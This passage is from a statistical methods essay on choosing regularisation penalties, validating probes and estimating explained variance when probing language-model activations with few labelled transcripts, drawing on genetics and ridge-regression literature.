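Since weak directions already act like a ridge penalty, adding another can shrink the useful coefficients too much. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best additional penalty, in one setting, as

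λ = (number of relevant features × noise variance) / (sum of their squared effects) − λ_w

where λ_w is the shrinkage that noise already causes. In the example, the first term is 1,000. If the 4,000 weak directions had a variance of 2.5 instead of 0.5, λ_w would be about 10,000, and the formula would give a penalty of −9,000.

A penalty that low would not work with only 4,000 weak directions. The penalty has to stay above the negative of the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which puts the limit at about −7,000 here. The probe amplifies the noise more and more as the penalty approaches that limit. A penalty of −5,000 would still reduce the error, from about 0.76 to 0.72.

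*On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) derives the exact error of ridge when n and p are both large, and finds the same effect. According to *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024), the best penalty can be zero or negative when there are many features and the signal is moderately strong compared with the noise. That paper credits Kobak and colleagues (2020) with finding a case of this in real data.

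Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, study negative ridge penalties for small data sets in which the signal lies in low-variance directions. Ordinary ridge shrinks the coefficients most along these directions, whereas a negative penalty enlarges them most there. Kim and Oh allow a negative penalty only if the ridge criterion still has a unique minimum, which it can't have when there are more features than examples (p > n). Some directions then have no effect on the training scores, and larger coefficients along them would lower the criterion without limit. The dual formula still gives an answer because it restricts the coefficient vector to weighted sums of the training rows, which have no component along those directions.

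For a probe with 100 labels, these results are mainly a reason to include very small penalties in the search. A negative penalty helps only in special cases, and its benefit can be smaller than the uncertainty in a test on a few dozen examples.

### Learning curves on language-model embeddings

Buckmann and Hill measured accuracy with few labels on 17 text-classification tasks with two to four classes, such as detecting spam or irony. They put each text in a prompt containing the classification question and trained logistic probes with a ridge penalty on the 4,096-dimensional embeddings. Average accuracy was 0.69 with 10 labelled texts, 0.75 with 30, 0.80 with 100, 0.82 with 250 and 0.83 with 400. GPT-4, then a leading model, averaged 0.77 without any labelled examples.

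Such results would be impossible with 4,096 independent features, but they are consistent with the genetic formula if the effective number of features is small. For a balanced yes-or-no task, the formula gives the correlation r between the prediction and a hidden, normally distributed score, and the accuracy is then 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The table compares four of the measured curves with the formula, with h (the explained share of the hidden score) and M fitted to each curve.

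| Task | h | M | Labels: 10 | 30 | 100 | 250 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, measured | | | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Formula | 0.93 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Irony, measured | | | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Formula | 0.85 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Hate speech, measured | | | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Formula | 0.46 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
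| Spam, measured | | | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Formula | 1.00 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves that rise and level off, so the close match doesn't prove the formula's assumptions. But the covariance spectrum gives similar values of M without using the labels. If the first component holds 23 per cent of the variance, as in the median task, the participation ratio can't exceed 1/0.23², or about 19.

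The prompt probably helps keep this number low. Without it, the first component held only 10 per cent of the variance in the median task, which raises the limit on the participation ratio to 100. Accuracy also fell in most tasks, as the formula would predict. In two tasks where Buckmann and Hill compared different wordings, prompts with few or no instructions lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 when there were few labels. Ending each transcript with a question about the behaviour might similarly improve a probe's accuracy, but the probe would then partly measure the model's judgement of the transcript instead of the state that produced the behaviour.

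Buckmann and Hill also attribute the good results with few labels to correlation between the embedding coordinates, which means the probe doesn't have to find a few relevant ones. They expect at least one of 4,096 unrelated coordinates to separate the classes perfectly by chance when there are seven or fewer examples per class. The lasso generally did worse than ridge on small samples but often caught up on larger ones, in many cases using fewer than five coordinates.

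The weakest penalty they tried consistently gave the highest accuracy, with 10 labels as well as with 100. This fits the idea that the weak directions already provide some shrinkage, but it doesn't show that the best penalty is zero, because they used their software's default list of penalties, which stops at a hundredth of the strongest one when features outnumber examples.

These tasks are easier than many that interest researchers studying model behaviour. Most have clearly defined classes, and the model is asked directly for the answer in the prompt. The hardest task was classifying statements about monetary policy into three classes, for which the annotators had needed a detailed guide. Accuracy there was 0.46 with 10 labels, 0.58 with 100 and 0.63 with 400. The effective number of features could be much larger for a subtle behaviour in long, varied transcripts, and researchers can check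 this on unlabelled transcripts before labelling any.

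## Choosing the penalty when labels are scarce

Ridge regression, the lasso and penalised logistic regression all need a value for λ. The usual practice is to try several values and keep the one that predicts best on labels left out of the fit, because training error is lowest with no penalty. Tyagi and Heimersheim instead fixed λ in advance to avoid using scarce positive examples for tuning. A third option is to estimate λ from the likelihood, which uses every label in the fit but depends on the prior being roughly right.

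### Cross-validation step by step

Suppose a researcher has 100 labelled transcripts and wants to compare seven penalties. Five-fold cross-validation works as follows.

1. Divide the transcripts at random into five folds of 20, with about the same share of positives in each.
2. For each penalty, fit a probe on four folds and score it on the fifth. Repeat until every fold has been left out once.
3. Average the five scores for each penalty and choose the penalty with the best average.
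4. Refit the probe with that penalty on all 100 transcripts.

A different random division of the transcripts would give somewhat different scores. *An Empirical Study of Univariate and Genetic Algorithm-Based Feature Selection* therefore suggests averaging the scores over several divisions. Averaging reduces the variation caused by the choice of division, but not the larger uncertainty from having only 100 transcripts.

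Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every transcript its own fold, so each fit uses 99 of the 100 labels. That would normally take 100 fits per penalty, but ridge regression needs only one. Let H = XXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹, the matrix that turns the observed scores into fitted scores. Its diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the weight of transcript i's own score in its fitted value. The error the probe would make on transcript i if it had never seen that transcript is

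(observed score − fitted score) / (1 − Hᵢᵢ)

If the model has an unpenalised intercept, the features have to be centred and Hᵢᵢ increases by 1/n.

In the toy data set with λ = 1, the fitted scores are 0.625 and 0.125, and both diagonal entries are 0.625. The ordinary errors are 0.375 and −0.125, and dividing them by 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 gives 1 and −1/3. Fitting on one transcript at a time gives the same errors. Fitting on the second transcript, whose score is 0, gives effects of zero, so the probe predicts 0 for the first, an error of 1. Fitting on the first gives effects of (1/3, 0, 1/3), which predict 1/3 for the second, an error of −1/3.

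The squared leave-one-out errors add up to 1.11 at λ = 1, and their sum falls towards 1 as λ grows. Minimising it would therefore make the penalty infinite and set every effect to zero, as maximising the likelihood did for the same two transcripts. Logistic probes have no exact leave-one-out shortcut, though approximate ones exist.

### How noisy the scores are

If a probe classifies 40 of 50 held-out transcripts correctly, its accuracy is 80 per cent with a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points. Halving the standard error would take 200 transcripts. Probes trained with different reasonable penalties often differ in accuracy by less than 5 points, so the penalty that scores best may do so by chance.

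Comparing two penalties on the same transcripts is more precise than comparing them on separate sets, because the two probes make the same prediction for most transcripts. Suppose the probes disagree on five of 50 transcripts, and the first is right on four of those. The difference in accuracy is 6 points with a standard error of about 4.4, which is too uncertain to show which penalty is better.

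The one-standard-error rule, which Breiman and colleagues introduced for decision trees in 1984, addresses this by choosing the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. Suppose the accuracies for penalties of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 are 78, 80, 79, 75 and 66 per cent. With a standard error of 5.7 points, the cutoff is 74.3 per cent, so the rule picks 10,000 instead of 100. A stronger penalty usually gives a shorter list of features for the lasso, and it moves the direction of a ridge-penalised logistic probe closer to the difference between the class means.

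The rule assumes that too much shrinkage does less harm than too little, which is doubtful when many small effects carry the signal. This matters most when labels are scarce, because the standard error is then large enough to allow very strong penalties. The rule also uses the standard error of a single score, which overstates the uncertainty about the difference in score between two penalties.

### The score used for tuning

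The score a researcher reports may be a poor one for choosing λ. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) used ridge regression to predict brain responses to 720 images from the features of image networks. He reported the correlation between predicted and measured responses, but chose among 29 penalties by squared error. A correlation doesn't change when all the predictions shrink by the same factor, and λ mainly controls shrinkage. In his simulations, choosing by correlation often led to the weakest penalty on the list, even when the signal was strong. Choosing by squared error never led to the weakest penalty at the brain locations with reliable responses.

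Accuracy changes in steps, so with 20 labels many penalties get the same score. AUC has the same weakness because it depends only on the ranking. For yes-or-no labels, logistic loss is better for choosing the penalty because it responds to small changes in the predicted probabilities.

Pooling predictions from different folds can also distort a probe's measured performance. When a fold contains unusually high scores, the remaining folds have a lower average, and a probe that has learned nothing predicts that lower average. In Leutenegger's data, predicting the training average gave a pooled correlation of −0.092 instead of zero. The distortion is most extreme with leave-one-out, where a probe that always predicts the average of the other transcripts has a correlation of exactly −1 with the true scores, and an AUC of 0 for yes-or-no labels. An AUC far below 0.5 may therefore be due to this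 artefact and not a reversed signal.

### Why the winning score is too high

Even with a good score, the best of several noisy results is on average better than the truth. This is the winner's curse again, applied to penalties instead of features. Suppose a researcher scores ten penalties on the same 50 transcripts, each penalty has a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The best of the ten scores will average nearly 83 per cent. Layers differ more than penalties do, so their errors are less correlated and the best score is further from the truth. With 32 layers that all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and a correlation of 0.5, the best score would average about 88 per cent.

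Nested cross-validation removes this bias by scoring the whole procedure on transcripts that were not used to choose the penalty. With 100 transcripts, the outer loop leaves out 20 at a time. The researcher runs five-fold cross-validation on the other 80, chooses a penalty, refits the probe on all 80 with that penalty, and then scores it on the 20. The average of the five outer scores estimates how well a probe tuned this way predicts new transcripts. To get the final probe, she runs the inner procedure on all 100.

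The five outer rounds may choose different penalties or features, and how much they differ gives some idea of how well the data determine these choices. The gene study *Enhancing Interpretability of Gene Signatures with Prior Biological Knowledge* kept only features that appeared in a minimum number of the lists from its outer rounds.

### Choices made before the split

A more serious error is to select features on the full data set and cross-validate only the final fit. Suppose the labels of 100 transcripts are random, half of them positive, and the researcher keeps the 20 of 16,384 independent SAE units most strongly correlated with the labels. Each of the 20 will have a correlation of about 0.35 in absolute value by chance. Because the researcher selected the units using all 100 transcripts, including those each fold later leaves out, a cross-validated probe on the 20 units would be more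 than 90 per cent accurate, although its accuracy on new transcripts would be 50 per cent.

Ambroise and McLachlan drew attention to this error in 2002, when it was common in studies that classified tumours by gene activity. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* calls it the most severe form of information leak and reports finding it in a fairly large number of later publications. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* cites an experiment in which it produced perfect classification of fake data. The remedy is to repeat the selection inside every fold, using only that fold's training transcripts.

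*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a milder leak, in which researchers find candidate gene sets on training data but use the same validation data to pick the best set and report its accuracy. Choosing a layer by its cross-validated accuracy and then reporting that accuracy is the same mistake. Steps that don't use the labels, such as finding principal components, can't leak them, and researchers can run them on unlabelled transcripts.

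### A tuned penalty against a default

Gao and colleagues compared a tuned penalty with a fixed one on six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used six data sets of human-written text and trained a separate ridge-penalised logistic probe for each layer. They split the examples at random five times, each time using about 64 per cent for training, 16 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing.

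The RAPTOR method tries 100 penalty strengths spanning a factor of a million and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. It starts with the strongest, so ties go to the stronger penalty. It then refits the probe on the training and validation data together. Because the loss is averaged over examples, RAPTOR scales λ, which multiplies the penalty, in inverse proportion to the number of examples. This keeps the balance between the total loss and the penalty the same.

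Tuning the penalty raised test accuracy by an average of 3.52 percentage points across layers, and by 3.08 points at the layer with the best validation accuracy. The table gives the average gain over the six models for each data set. The last column shows how many of 28 layers were ones where a linear boundary could separate the training data without error.

| Data set | Accuracy of tuned probe, average over layers | Gain from tuning (points) | Separable layers |
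|---|---|---|---|
| Common claims | 71% | 6.0 | 24 |
| Hate speech | 74% | 5.4 | 26 |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 75% | 4.8 | 22 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 88% | 1.9 | 28 |
| Film reviews | 91% | 2.1 | 26 |
| Cities | 92% | 0.8 | 26 |

Tuning the penalty helped most where the probes were least accurate. This fits the formula λ = σ²/τ², because noisier labels require a stronger penalty and the fixed penalty didn't change with the noise. Separability doesn't explain the pattern, since it was common on every data set and universal on one where tuning helped little.

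The fixed penalty was equivalent to C = 1, the setting Tyagi and Heimersheim used. That is a very weak penalty with thousands of standardised features, so the experiment may mainly show that this default is a bad choice. A stronger fixed penalty might have produced much of the gain, but Gao and colleagues didn't test one.

They also compared RAPTOR with three other methods:

- **Difference of means.** RAPTOR's lead of about 7 points averaged over layers shrank to 3.96 at the best layer. Part of this gap may come from the threshold, which the mean-difference probe placed halfway between the two class averages without fitting it.
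- **Gaussian Concept Subspace**, which represents a concept as a distribution over directions. RAPTOR had the higher average over layers in all 36 combinations of model and data set. At the best layer its accuracy averaged 86.64 per cent, against 84.89 per cent.
- **xRFM**, a nonlinear method. The two were almost equal, at 81.85 per cent for RAPTOR and 81.88 per cent for xRFM averaged over layers, and 86.64 and 86.37 per cent at the best layer. On CounterFact, RAPTOR's lead at the best layer fell from 1.94 points to 0.01 when all statements about a subject had to be on the same side of the split.

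Tuning also made the learned directions more consistent across the 20 refits described earlier, even though RAPTOR chose a new penalty each time. The cosine similarity between directions is 1 if they all agree. For the typical combination of model and data set, its average over layers was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 with the fixed penalty. It was 0.95 for Gaussian Concept Subspace and 0.99 for the difference of means. The figure of 0.70 for xRFM is not strictly comparable, because it refers to standardised features and the others to raw ones.

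### Signal and noise in the learned direction

To explain these results, Gao and colleagues analyse a simplified model with independent, normally distributed features and labels that depend on one true direction. They split the learned coefficient vector into a signal part of length a along the true direction and a noise part of length b perpendicular to it.

For a given strength of signal in the labels, accuracy depends only on the ratio a/b, because multiplying all the coefficients by the same number doesn't move any transcript across the boundary. The cosine similarity between two probes trained on separate samples is roughly a²/(a² + b²), which is 0.5 when a equals b and 0.9 when a is three times b. If the true direction determined every label without error, the accuracies in these two cases would be 75 and 90 per cent.

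When the penalty λ is very small, the probe fits the noise in the labels and the length b is large. A moderate penalty reduces b more than it reduces the length a, so the direction improves. Beyond some point, increasing λ no longer improves the ratio of a to b and may lower it.

In this model accuracy and stability always rise and fall together, but in the experiment the difference of means was the most stable method and the least accurate. Correlated features can explain this, because with them a method can consistently find a direction other than the best one. The similarity formula also assumes separate samples, but any two refits shared about four fifths of their data. A measured stability of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean that a was three times b.

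The theory also predicts that accuracy depends on the numbers of examples and features only through their ratio, n/p. Gao and colleagues tested this in 12 combinations of model, data set and layer. They trained on six training set sizes and compared the measured accuracy with a prediction based on the theory. The median rank correlation was 0.86 and the median ordinary correlation was 0.90.

This is weak support. The number of features was constant within each comparison, so the test couldn't distinguish an effect of n/p from an effect of n, and accuracy would rise with more examples under almost any theory. The reported result for each combination also uses the penalty that gave the highest rank correlation, which makes it too favourable in the same way as a tuned probe's score.

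The experiment doesn't show how to tune the penalty with ten labels. Most of its data went into training. The rounding of the reported accuracies suggests that the Cities test set had about 300 statements, which implies nearly 1,000 for training and 240 for choosing the penalty. With ten labels split in the same proportions, the validation set would contain one or two examples, and nearly all the penalties would tie.

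### A penalty of 14.7 million

A study with more features than examples shows how nested cross-validation works in practice and why a reported λ is hard to interpret. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether the language model Gemma3-27B can notice changes to its own activations, using 500 concepts such as bread and justice. For each concept, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words from the activation for a prompt about the concept. They added four times the resulting vector to the model's activations at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Another language model judged the answers.

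Each concept had 100 trials. The model reported an injected thought in 38 per cent of trials on average, but the rate ranged from 0 per cent for some concepts to 100 per cent for others. The researchers then tested how well the concept vector predicts this rate, using a regression with 500 examples and 5,376 features.

They centred the vectors and the rates and used nested cross-validation with five outer and three inner folds. They used the inner folds to choose among 25 penalties spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100 million. The chosen penalty was about 1.47 × 10⁷, the third largest, in all five outer rounds. The predictions explained 44.4 per cent of the variance in detection rates on concepts left out of the fit. Projecting each vector onto the difference between the average vectors of well-detected and poorly detected concepts explained 30.9 per cent.

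A penalty of 14.7 million is less extreme than it sounds because the concept vectors are very long, with an average length of 4,664. Their squared lengths average nearly 23 million, or about 4,200 per coordinate, whereas a standardised feature has a variance of 1. Multiplying all features by c divides the coefficients by c, so λ has to be multiplied by c² to give the same predictions. Dividing the vectors by 65 would bring the average variance of their coordinates close to 1, and the same fit would then need a λ of about 3,500.

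A λ of 3,500 is an ordinary amount of shrinkage for 5,376 features. Under the random-effects prior, λ = p(1 − h)/h, where p is the number of features and h is the explained share, so this λ corresponds to an h of about 0.6. That is plausible given the 44.4 per cent achieved on new concepts, because a probe trained on a limited sample can't capture the whole explained share. This penalty would keep nearly all of the estimate along a direction with 18 per cent of the total variance, and a little over 40 per cent of it along a direction with 0.1 per cent of the variance.

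The value of λ also depends on software conventions. Some programs sum the losses and others average them, which changes λ by a factor of n. Some include a factor of one half, and some take C, the inverse of the penalty, instead of λ. A study that reports λ should also report the scale of the features and the formula it minimised. The effective degrees of freedom are easier to compare across studies because they don't depend on these conventions.

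### Choosing the penalty by likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability that the model gives to all the observed labels, averaged over the effects that the prior allows. If λ is too large, the probe cannot account for the labels. If λ is too small, the prior allows such varied effects that the model spreads its probability over many possible sets of labels, leaving little for the observed set. Choosing the λ that maximizes the marginal likelihood avoids both extremes. Restricted maximum likelihood is a version of this method.

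The marginal likelihood is the probability of the first label before any labels are seen, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on up to the last label given all the others. Leave-one-out cross-validation measures only the last of these predictions, averaged over which label comes last. A penalty that predicts poorly with few labels but well with nearly all of them can therefore score well on leave-one-out and still have a low marginal likelihood.

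The likelihood uses every label, requires no random split of the data, and varies smoothly with λ. But if a few effects are large and the rest are zero, a normal prior is wrong, and the λ with the highest likelihood may not predict best. Cross-validation measures prediction error directly, so it is safer when the prior is doubtful and there are enough labels to measure that error precisely.

Neither method can choose λ reliably from very few labels. When the effective number of features M is well above the number of labels n, the standard error of the explained share is roughly √(2M)/n. For M = 1,200, it is about 2.4 with 20 labels, 0.5 with 100 and 0.1 with 500. The share must lie between 0 and 1, so 20 labels give almost no information about it, and therefore about the right λ.

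Probing researchers have also used the likelihood to compare representations. According to *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics* (2023), earlier experiments had found that probes on random representations were sometimes nearly as accurate as probes on trained models' representations, so accuracy alone was poor evidence that a representation contained linguistic information. Immer and colleagues, in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), proposed using the marginal likelihood, also called the model evidence, instead of accuracy.

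### A procedure for 20, 100 and 500 labels

With 20 labels, the researcher should fix the penalty and the layer before looking at the labels. She can standardise the features on unlabelled transcripts and assume that they explain half the variance of a behaviour score, which gives λ = p for a linear probe, where p is the number of features. For a logistic probe, C = 4/p (about 0.001 with 4,096 features) keeps the predicted log-odds within a plausible range. To estimate the AUC, she can leave out one positive and one negative at a time and count how often the positive gets the higher score. With ten of each, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.1. She should also refit with penalties ten times weaker and ten times stronger, and not rely on any conclusion that changes.

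With 100 labels, a researcher can do limited tuning by trying seven penalties, each ten times the one before, with the fixed value in the middle. Nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds, repeated over about ten random divisions, gives a fair score. The inner folds should choose the penalty by squared error or logistic loss, and any feature selection has to happen inside them. If the best penalty beats the middle one by less than the standard error of the difference, the middle one is the safer choice. Comparing two or three layers is better than comparing all of them. The likelihood gives a useful second estimate of the penalty λ, and if the two estimates are far apart, the labels probably don't determine λ well.

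With 500 labels, she can tune the penalty, the layer and the number of features together. One way is to set 100 transcripts aside at the start and run ten-fold cross-validation on the other 400, with penalties about a factor of three apart. She then uses the 100 only once, at the end. An accuracy of 80 per cent on those 100 has a standard error of 4 points. Nested cross-validation takes more computing but scores all 500 transcripts, which reduces the standard error to about 1.8 points. In either case, she should keep transcripts from the same source in the same fold. If the chosen penalty is the weakest or strongest on the list, she should extend the list and repeat the search before scoring the final probe.

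## Counting the features that matter and testing single effects

Besides accuracy, a researcher with a well-tuned probe could report the explained share, which is the proportion of variance in the behaviour that all the features together explain. She could also estimate how many features have non-zero effects, or try to list them. A few hundred labels can give a rough estimate of the explained share. Counting or listing the features with non-zero effects usually takes thousands of labels, and the count may remain uncertain even then.

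### Estimating the share without the single effects

By 2010, geneticists had linked about 50 DNA variants to human height, but together these explained only about 5 per cent of its variance. In *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010) estimated the contribution of all measured variants at once instead of testing them one by one. Using 294,831 variants and 3,925 people, they attributed 45 per cent of the variance in height to these variants, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. Most of this had gone undetected because the individual effects were too small to pass a significance test.

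They estimated the variances by restricted maximum likelihood, as in ridge regression, but the logic is easier to see in a simpler calculation they used as a check. For each of the 7.7 million pairs of people, they computed the similarity of their DNA and the squared difference in their standardised heights. If the variants matter, pairs with more similar DNA should differ less in height. A straight line fitted to these points had an intercept of 1.98, which estimates twice the variance of height, and a slope of −1.01, which estimates minus twice the variance due to the variants. The variants' estimated share of the variance is therefore 1.01/1.98, or 0.51. A researcher with 200 transcripts could do the same with the 19,900 pairs of transcripts, using the similarity of their features.

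Yang and colleagues first removed people until no pair was more closely related than distant cousins, because close relatives also share an environment. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data*, a later study of 14,419 African-American adults, found a similar share of 44.7 per cent, but its authors remained concerned that slight hidden relatedness could bias such estimates. Transcripts generated from the same template are like close relatives. They share features, but they may also share a label for reasons the features don't capture, so the researcher should keep only one from each template.

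The share also covers only what the measured features can capture. In one of Yang and colleagues' simulations, 2,000 variants accounted for 80 per cent of a trait. The average estimate was 82 per cent when the data included those variants and 68 per cent when only their correlated neighbours remained. The estimate would fall in the same way if an SAE lacked a unit for part of a behaviour.

### How precise the share is

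In *Statistical Power to Detect Genetic (Co)Variance of Complex Traits Using SNP Data*, Visscher, Hemani and colleagues (2014) derived the standard error used earlier, √(2M)/n, by treating the estimate as a regression over pairs of examples. The n examples form about n²/2 pairs, and the variance of their similarity is 1/M, where M is the effective number of features.

For common DNA variants, M is about 50,000. The formula gives 0.081 for 3,925 people, and the reported standard error was 0.083.

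If M is 1,200, as in the GPT-2 XL example, 200 transcripts give a standard error of about 0.24. An estimated share of 0.5 would then have a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.98, which is too wide for most uses.

An estimate of zero can also be due to chance. In *Ubiquitous Polygenicity of Human Complex Traits*, an analysis of 49 traits in Koreans, the software set the share for two insulin-related traits to zero because the estimates were slightly negative. The researchers note that the true shares could still be small and positive. With 200 transcripts and M = 1,200, about one sample in nine would give a negative estimate even if the true share were 0.3.

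A researcher can estimate the total signal without knowing how many effects there are. Bonnet, Gassiat and Lévy-Leduc (2014), in *Heritability estimation in high dimensional linear mixed models*, proved that a likelihood estimate approaches the true share of variance explained as the data grow, even if an unknown proportion of the effects are zero. *Misspecification Analysis of High-Dimensional Random Effects Models for Estimation of Signal-to-Noise Ratios* (2022) extends such guarantees to cases where the assumed distributions of both the effects and the noise are wrong. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference for Multivariate High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2025) notes that the total signal can be estimated even when the individual coefficients cannot.

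Correlated features make the share harder to estimate. Verzelen and Gassiat (2016), in *Adaptive estimation of High-Dimensional Signal-to-Noise Ratios*, make no assumption about which directions the effects favour. They prove that if many features have effects and the covariance of the features is known, the best possible error is of order √p/n. The formula above has the same rate, so a better method can't remove the need for labels. If the covariance is unknown and has no special structure, and far more features have effects than there are labels, essentially no method can estimate the share reliably.

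A simple estimator weights each part of the signal by the variance of its direction. If a behaviour depends on a direction with a fifth of the average variance, a true share of 0.5 will look like 0.1. The random-effects prior avoids this bias by assuming that effect sizes are unrelated to the variance of their directions, which may be false for activations. Another way to avoid it is to estimate the covariance from unlabelled transcripts. A rough calculation from the required precision suggests that, with n labels, about n² transcripts would be enough if no direction has a very small variance. For 200 labels, that is 40,000 transcripts.

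### Why a few hundred labels can't fix the number

As the earlier example showed, 100 transcripts are too few to distinguish 5,000 effects of 0.01 from 50 effects of 0.1, which also explain half the variance. Doubling that to 200 hardly helps, because each marginal estimate still has a standard error of about 0.07. About 25 of the 5,000 estimates would exceed 0.2 in absolute value in the first case and about 27 in the second, a difference smaller than the sample-to-sample variation of about five. The sum of the squared estimates, which determines the explained share, has the same expected value in both cases.

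With 1,000 transcripts, about 12 estimates would exceed 0.1 if there were 5,000 effects and about 33 if there were 50, so the researcher could tell these cases apart. But if 500 features had effects of about 0.03, which would also explain half the variance, about 15 estimates would exceed 0.1. That is too close to 12 for her to tell 500 effects from 5,000.

In 2002 Storey proposed a way to estimate the null fraction, the proportion of features that have no effect, from each feature's p-value. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no effect. For a feature with no effect, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Real effects tend to produce small p-values, so most p-values above 0.5 should belong to features with no effect. Since only about half of the features with no effect will have p-values above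 0.5, doubling the share of p-values in that range gives an estimate of the null fraction.

With 200 transcripts, if 50 of the 5,000 features had effects of 0.1 and the rest had none, this method would give an average null fraction of 99.4 per cent, close to the true value of 99 per cent. If all 5,000 had effects of 0.01, it would give an average of 99.1 per cent, although the true value would be zero. The estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Effects much smaller than their standard errors hardly change the p-values, so the method counts nearly all of them as absent. The estimate is best treated as a rough upper limit on the null fraction.

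Efron and colleagues developed a related quantity for single features, the local false discovery rate. It is the probability that a feature has no effect, given its estimate:

(null fraction × density of such estimates without an effect) / (density of such estimates among all features)

A smoothed histogram of all the estimates gives the denominator of the local false discovery rate. If only 50 of the 5,000 features have effects, each 0.1 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, an estimate of 0.21 has a p-value of 0.003 but a local false discovery rate of 89 per cent. For an estimate of 0.35, the rate is 33 per cent. If all 5,000 features have effects, both rates are zero. We can't distinguish these cases with 200 labels, so we can't determine the local false discovery rate.

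Counting the features with nonzero effects is hard partly because no data set can distinguish an effect of zero from one of 0.0001. Counting the effects that exceed a threshold, say 0.05, gives a definite number that more labels can determine.

### How many labels a single effect needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect. The table shows how many transcripts a test needs to reach 80 per cent power for a given correlation between a feature and the behaviour score. The last column uses the Bonferroni correction for 16,384 tests, which divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of any false discovery below 5 per cent.

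| Correlation | Share of variance explained | Transcripts for one planned test | Transcripts after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 29 | 104 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 85 | 320 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 194 | 740 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 780 | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 3,100 | 12,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 78,000 | 300,000 |

With 100 labels, a researcher who tests every unit can therefore expect to find only effects that each explain about a quarter of the variance. Using 300 sentences, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that 146 of 24,576 units passed Holm's slightly less strict version of this correction, but the failures in their data depended heavily on a single word.

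The correction raises the required number of transcripts only about fourfold, even though it covers thousands of tests. Small effects account for most of the transcripts needed, because halving a correlation quadruples the number. A researcher who can name one unit in advance doesn't need the correction.

In height research, identifying individual genetic variants took far more data than estimating the share of variation they explain together. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* reports 12,111 variants that account for nearly all of the share due to common variants. Finding them took data from 5.4 million people, more than a thousand times as many as Yang and colleagues had used to estimate that share.

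### Overestimation after a threshold

The winner's curse, which agricultural geneticists also call the Beavis effect, arises because a weak effect passes a threshold mainly in samples where chance has increased its estimate. For a positive effect β with standard error s, let a = (threshold − β)/s. The average estimate in the samples where the feature passes is

β + s × (normal density at a) / (probability that a standard normal value exceeds a)

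For the marker in Goddard and colleagues' example, a is 1, so the formula gives 1 + 0.242/0.159, or about 2.5, which is their average.

The exaggeration grows as power falls. For a single test at the 5 per cent level, significant estimates are on average about 12 per cent too large when power is 80 per cent, about 41 per cent too large when it is 50 per cent, and about 3.6 times the true effect when it is 10 per cent.

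With 200 transcripts and 5,000 features, the Bonferroni threshold is a correlation of about 0.31. If 50 features have true effects of 0.1, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 7 per cent, and if one passes, its estimated effect will be at least three times its true effect.

Shrinking the estimates reduces the exaggeration. The alternative is to choose features on one set of transcripts and estimate their effects on another, where chance is as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment that split 1,200 text sequences this way, with 60 per cent used to train an SAE, 20 per cent to score its features and 20 per cent to test the chosen ones. With 200 labels, an even split leaves only 100 for choosing features, and the table above shows how little can be detected with that many.

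### Allowing some false discoveries

A researcher who plans to check her list by hand may accept a few wrong entries. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of selected features that have no effect:

1. Rank the m features by p-value, smallest first.
2. Choose a target rate q, such as 10 per cent.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and select the first k features.

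For 16,384 units and q = 10 per cent, the p-value threshold is 0.000006 if only one unit qualifies and 0.0006 if 100 do. With 200 transcripts, this lowers the required correlation from about 0.32 to 0.24. The procedure therefore helps most when many effects are detectable, and is almost as strict as Bonferroni when only one or two are.

The false discovery rate is an average over repeated studies, so any one list can contain a much larger fraction of false entries. The standard proof requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli is valid under any dependence, but with 16,384 units it divides every threshold by about 10.

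When a researcher tests marginal effects, near-copies of a unit that has an effect also count as correct discoveries. If a unit has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.95 with one that does, its marginal effect is still real. The procedure can therefore work as intended and still return twenty units when only one has an effect with the others held fixed.

### Shuffling the labels

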